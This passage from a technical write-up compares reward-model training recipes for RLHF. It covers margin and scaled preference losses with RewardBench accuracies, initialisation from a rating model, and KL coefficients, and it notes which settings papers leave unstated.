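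They tried three versions of the loss, because annotators had also recorded how strong each preference was, with $m$ running from 1 (slightly better) to 3 (much better). The margin version replaces the score gap $z$ with $z-m$, so a pair with $m=3$ needs a gap 3 points wider to reach the same loss. This pushes the scores apart. The scaled version multiplies the loss by $m$, which gives strong preferences more influence without asking for a wider gap. The average accuracies on RewardBench were:

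| Loss | Starting from Llama | Starting from the rating model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, $-\log\sigma(z)$ | 91.5% | 92.7% |
| Margin, $-\log\sigma(z-m)$ | 91.5% | 93.0% |
| Scaled, $-m\log\sigma(z)$ | 92.7% | 93.7% |

Starting from the rating model helped by 1.0 to 1.5 points. But the rating model already scored 93.0% before it saw any comparisons, and only the scaled loss improved on that. The runs that started from it also benefited from the ratings, so the experiment doesn't show whether the gain came from a better starting point or from more information. Wang and colleagues tried this because the ordinary model has a high loss at the start of training. A head that starts at zero would also avoid the high initial loss, but the main comparison did not include one.

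Moving the best model's weights further in the direction that training had taken them from the rating model raised its score by 0.4 points, to 94.1%. This increases the weights' distance from their starting point rather than limiting it. The step size was chosen from nearly 30 that were tried, so some of the gain may be luck.

The rating model's scores typically lie between 0 and 4, but the final model's scores on RewardBench ranged from −33.5 to 2.65. Starting with a narrow range of scores didn't keep the range narrow, although the extra step probably widened it too.

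| Recipe | Form of reward | Start | Shift and scale | Stated reason | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Average of three networks | Reward model trained before the policy in Atari | Mean 0, standard deviation 1 or 0.05 | Comparisons leave both open | Six other changes |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Linear head on a language model | Random head, variance $1/(d+1)$ | Reference summaries average 0 | None given | Three to ten seeds |
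| Huang and colleagues | Linear head on a language model | Same as OpenAI's | Reference summaries average 0, optional whitening | To follow OpenAI's recipe | Whitening on and off |
| Bewley and colleagues | Decision tree | One leaf with a reward of 0 | All rewards of one sign, fixed spread | Avoids rewarding longer or shorter episodes | Other parts of the method |
| Wang and colleagues | Linear head on a language model | Llama or a rating model | No set range | Rating model lowers the initial loss | Both starts, three losses |

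Wang and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.01 in their most successful policy training, and Huang and colleagues used 0.05. For a reward gap of 1 between two responses, the optimal policies would multiply the odds by $e^{100}$ and $e^{20}$, respectively. Real training stops far short of this, so the number of training steps and the learning rate also limit how far the policy moves.

### Settings that are hard to find

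Some papers give part of a recipe only by referring to an earlier paper. *PRIMT* (2025), a method that uses feedback from AI models to train simulated robots, is built on PEBBLE. Most of its comparison methods use PEBBLE's standard reward model, which the paper describes as a three-layer ensemble that follows the original design. Its table of reward-learning settings lists the clip length (100 steps) and the maximum number of feedback samples (20,000), but not the starting weights or any limits on the reward. Readers have to look for these in the earlier paper or its code, since a limit may exist even if *PRIMT* doesn't mention it.

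Even with OpenAI's code available, Huang and colleagues had to guess at some details, including the score for unfinished summaries and how OpenAI reused its prompts. For OpenAI's newer GPT systems, they cite a remark by Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, that the reward is read at a special token made for the purpose. The remark does not cover how OpenAI initialises the reward head or whether it bounds the output.
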